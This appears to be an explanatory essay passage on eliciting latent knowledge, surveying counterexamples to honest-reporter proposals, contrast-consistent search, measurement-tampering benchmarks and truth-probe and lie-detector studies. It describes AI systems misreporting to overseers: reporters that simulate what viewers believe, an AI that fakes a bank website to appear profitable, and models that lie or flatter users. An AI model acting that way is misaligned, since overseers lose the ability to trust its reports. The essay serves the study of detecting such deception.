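The two reporters do different calculations, so an auditor who studies them should be able to tell them apart. The auditor can hold the actions and the predicted video fixed while changing the predictor's other variables. The human simulator's answers can't change, because it doesn't use those variables, but the direct translator's answers will change if the auditor alters the right ones. The auditor can run this test without knowing anything about diamonds, so a narrow description is enough to distinguish these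 two reporters.

But a reporter that passes the test isn't necessarily honest, as one of Christiano and colleagues' proposals shows. They considered penalizing reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late, because the predictor computes the video last. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has inferred that a thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the video.

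Their counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first, and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to detect the theft. Once the tampering succeeds, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond will be there or that viewers will believe it is. This reporter often finishes earlier than the direct translator, so the penalty favors it. It uses variables other than the video, and it reports that the diamond is safe after the robber has taken it.

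To detect this fault, an auditor has to know which variable stands for the diamond and which for the viewers' belief. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that checks for a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. A complete narrow description would include that rule without identifying it as a test for diamonds.

An internalist could answer that a variable's causal role identifies it. The diamond variable might be the one that changes when the actions open the case, and that produces a bright patch in the predicted video unless the variable for the picture is on. This is a good reply, because an auditor could find such a variable by intervening on the predictor, and few others would fit. But the auditor also has to know which actions open the case and what the bright patch shows, and those are facts about how the predictor's inputs and outputs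 relate to the vault.

Causal role also can't distinguish two vaults that have the same predictor and produce the same video when one has always held a diamond and the other a glass copy. Like Oscar and his twin, the two systems are the same inside. Both reporters answer "yes", though only one vault contains a diamond. Since both report what their predictor computed, it would be odd to call only one of them dishonest.

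### Many translations fit the same answers

Even if we could guarantee that training produces a reporter that translates the predictor's states and never imitates a viewer, many different translations would still make all the training answers true.

Suppose the predictor's state consists of 20 variables, each on or off, so it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. A translation of "the diamond is on the pedestal" is a rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to every state. If people have labelled 1,000 different states, a rule that fits those labels can assign either answer to each of the other 1,047,576. That leaves 2^1,047,576 rules that fit the labels perfectly, and we want only one of them.

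Most of these rules are very complicated, and training can favor simple ones. But the intended rule may not be the simplest, especially if the predictor divides up the world very differently from us. If people have mislabelled some states, some rules will count the wrong labels as true, and so fit the training data better than the intended rule does. Asking more questions, with logical connections between them, doesn't remove the difficulty, because Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation.

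The objection assumes that a reporter may use the predictor's states without restriction. We could require a translation to be consistent with how the predictor works, for example by training the reporter on the conclusions of experts who have studied parts of the network. The experts could also trace a feature back to the point in training where it appeared. If it first appeared when the training data began to include videos of diamonds, that would support the label "diamond". But the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made, and the experts' labels would still depend on evidence from outside the network, such as what was in the videos.

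### Requiring smooth answers

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals for solving the problem, of which 32 won prizes. One winner, Sam Marks, proposed that a reporter's answers should not change abruptly when the world changes slightly.

A thief could commit a series of robberies, each time raising a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The first screen takes one second to go up, and each later screen takes half as long as the one before. In the tenth robbery, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer sees nothing wrong. The direct translator answers that the diamond has gone in all ten cases. The human simulator gives that answer for the first nine, then abruptly switches to answering that the diamond is still there.

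To penalize the switch, we need to say when two situations are close. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's activations in each, so training could penalize a reporter R by

|R(zᵢ) − R(zⱼ)| for every pair of situations where zᵢ and zⱼ are close

The Alignment Research Center replies that similar activations can represent very different situations. A predictor might describe the world in sentences, and adding the word "not" would change its activations very little while reversing what they describe. The direct translator would then have to switch abruptly between neighboring states, and the penalty could favor the human simulator. A more continuous way of describing the world might not help, because the world can also change abruptly. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can lead to a very different position a few seconds later.

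The proposal requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the distance between activations is a narrow substitute. The counterexample shows that this substitute can fail, but not that it would fail for the networks people actually train.

### Searching for truth without labels

The first well-known experiments on the problem used language models and questions with known answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a direction for truth without labels, since human labels might teach a probe to copy human mistakes.

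Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They record the model's activations on both and subtract the average for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. Training reduces

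[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the easy solution of giving every text a probability of one half. For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten datasets. One model had already trained on most of the datasets, so they left it out of the averages. Across the other five, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The unsupervised probes also transferred well between tasks, and those trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets.

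The result closest to the diamond story came from misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy didn't fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after), so the activations seemed to contain answers that the model wasn't giving. But the researchers add that the model behaved much the same when the earlier questions were answered correctly. The prompt may have lowered its accuracy just by being unfamiliar.

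The method finds a direction but doesn't establish which end of it means "true". The researchers tried both assignments on each test set and reported the better score, although they describe a way that could in principle choose between them without labels.

### What the search finds instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't favor truth over any other yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If h is 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, the lowest possible value. The proof doesn't establish that training would find such a probe.

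They then tested what training does find by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. They trained probes to find the direction in the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

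In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did badly on the review itself. In another version, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Earlier examples showed her answering questions about the topics of texts, and she answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes predicted her wrong answer for new texts about companies, although they were accurate on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer here.

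A probe that reports Alice's opinion behaves like a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect other unsupervised methods to have the same problem, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They also caution that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, the probe might track that opinion, or only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice.

Earlier in 2023, according to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found the truth. Farquhar and colleagues also trained comparison probes with correct labels, and these worked well in all their experiments. In the vault, however, people can't supply correct labels for the cases that matter.

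### Models that err on cue and measurements that lie

Researchers then built tests in which they knew the truth but could withhold it from the method being tested. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues used models trained to give wrong answers on cue. When such a model answers wrongly, researchers can check whether a probe's prediction matches the correct answer or the model's output. The cue makes errors easy to produce, but a model that learned to mislead people on its own might represent the truth differently.

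*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. Each starts with a list containing a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber then take several actions, after which three measurements check the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the list's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, so the hardness measurement stays the same, and changes to the program make the other two measurements come out as usual.

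The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always agree with the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in which they may not. The method under test gets the measurements for every program, but no labels showing which untrusted programs involve tampering. All three measurements indicate a diamond in 10,000 of the untrusted programs, but the diamond is gone in 2,000 of those. A classifier that always followed the measurements would be right about every trusted program and wrong about those 2,000.

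Roger and colleagues built four such datasets, including another in which an AI has to earn a certain profit and may plan to fake the company's bank website instead. Their detection methods did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. A model trained on the true labels easily classified the diamonds correctly, so the difficulty lay in finding the right rule without those labels.

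These tests resemble the vault more than questions about cats do, because a classifier can succeed in training by predicting the measurements. They are still artificial, because the researchers wrote the tampering into the programs by hand, and in the stories about profit they used GPT-4 to judge both what an auditor would find and whether the money was really there.

### Do truth probes carry over to new subjects?

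Most truth probes learn from labelled statements, so like the reporter, they must generalize from questions people can answer to questions they can't. Recent studies disagree about how well the probes do this, partly because they test different distribution shifts.

Some papers report that probes transfer almost perfectly. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one of three subjects (geography, science and history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. The experiment used one small model, and the probes may have detected the surface structure of the texts. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied five models fine-tuned to answer incorrectly. Probes trained on one set of questions had an AUROC above 0.99 on a different set for four of the models, and 0.91 for the fifth. But the fine-tuning itself may have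 changed the activations, and a probe that detected this change would do just as well.

Probes can also fail on much smaller changes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on the original statements but ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. A direction that tracked whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would produce this pattern, because adding "not" to a true statement makes it false but leaves the other words the same. Probes from the middle layers handled the negated statements well. The paper cites an earlier observation by Levinstein and Herrmann that probes trained on statements without "not" fail on negated ones.

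Whether a probe transfers can also depend on the subject. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes transfer between three tests of factual recall, but that directions for more specialized subjects are unrelated to one another. A reporter would then have no single direction that marks true answers on every subject.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model can contain both general and narrow directions for truth, which would reconcile these results. Its probes transferred well between most of the five types of truth it tested, including empirical, logical and ethical, but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed even where probes trained on a single type had missed it. The similarity between two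 probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well one would do on the other's data (R² = 0.98). Measuring that similarity for a new type requires a probe trained on it, so this doesn't help when nobody has labels for that type.

The failure on sycophantic lying is the most worrying for the diamond problem, because sycophantic answers, like the human simulator's, depend on the listener's opinion.

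### Truth, belief and the expected answer

A probe that generalizes to new data may still track something other than truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained to accept false facts. Truth probes tended to classify those facts as true, strongly in multiple-choice questions and more moderately in chats. This is the right result if the probe is meant to report what the model has learned, as the direct translator would, but not if it is meant to track the world. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) also suggests that truth probes may detect a model's beliefs, and finds that their outputs help predict whether the model will take back a wrong answer.

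*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to training probes on correct labels, because the labels record what is true, not what the model knows. A probe with only two categories also has to classify a statement as true or false even when the model has no information about it.

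To separate a model's belief from its answer, researchers need models that say things they don't believe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses role-play to produce such statements. It treats a claim as the model's default belief if the model, acting as an ordinary assistant, states it consistently across five attempts. The model then plays a character who denies the claim, and the paper finds that existing probes can fail to recover the default belief. The test includes only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so it can't distinguish a probe for belief from a probe for truth.

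In a harder test, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tried four lie detectors on 31 models that had been prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models whose hidden beliefs he had verified from their written reasoning. The two detectors that used activations and the one that used output probabilities all got much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning stayed fairly accurate, at 82% when lies and honest answers were weighted equally. But the verification had favored models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning, which made this detector's task easier. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

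The closest recent parallel to the two reporters is in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which trains a truth probe only on cases where the model complies with a rule about how to answer. In those cases, the true answer determines the prescribed one, so the data can't show which of them the probe has learned. The probe can pass every test on similar cases and still fail when the true answer no longer determines the prescribed one. Even then, the truth may still be readable from the activations. When the researchers added contexts where the two answers varied independently, a new probe recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the model's final layer, but this required labelled examples in which the two answers disagreed.

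Nobody has such labels for thefts that no person can detect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to work around this by telling a model during training how good each evaluator is, then asking it in use for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar proposal, in which each training answer comes with a number for how carefully people judged it. Its counterexample is a model that learns which answers go with which numbers in real data. Because no real evaluator is ideal, a request for an ideal judgment would contain a number the model had never seen, and the model might answer as if the number were a typo.
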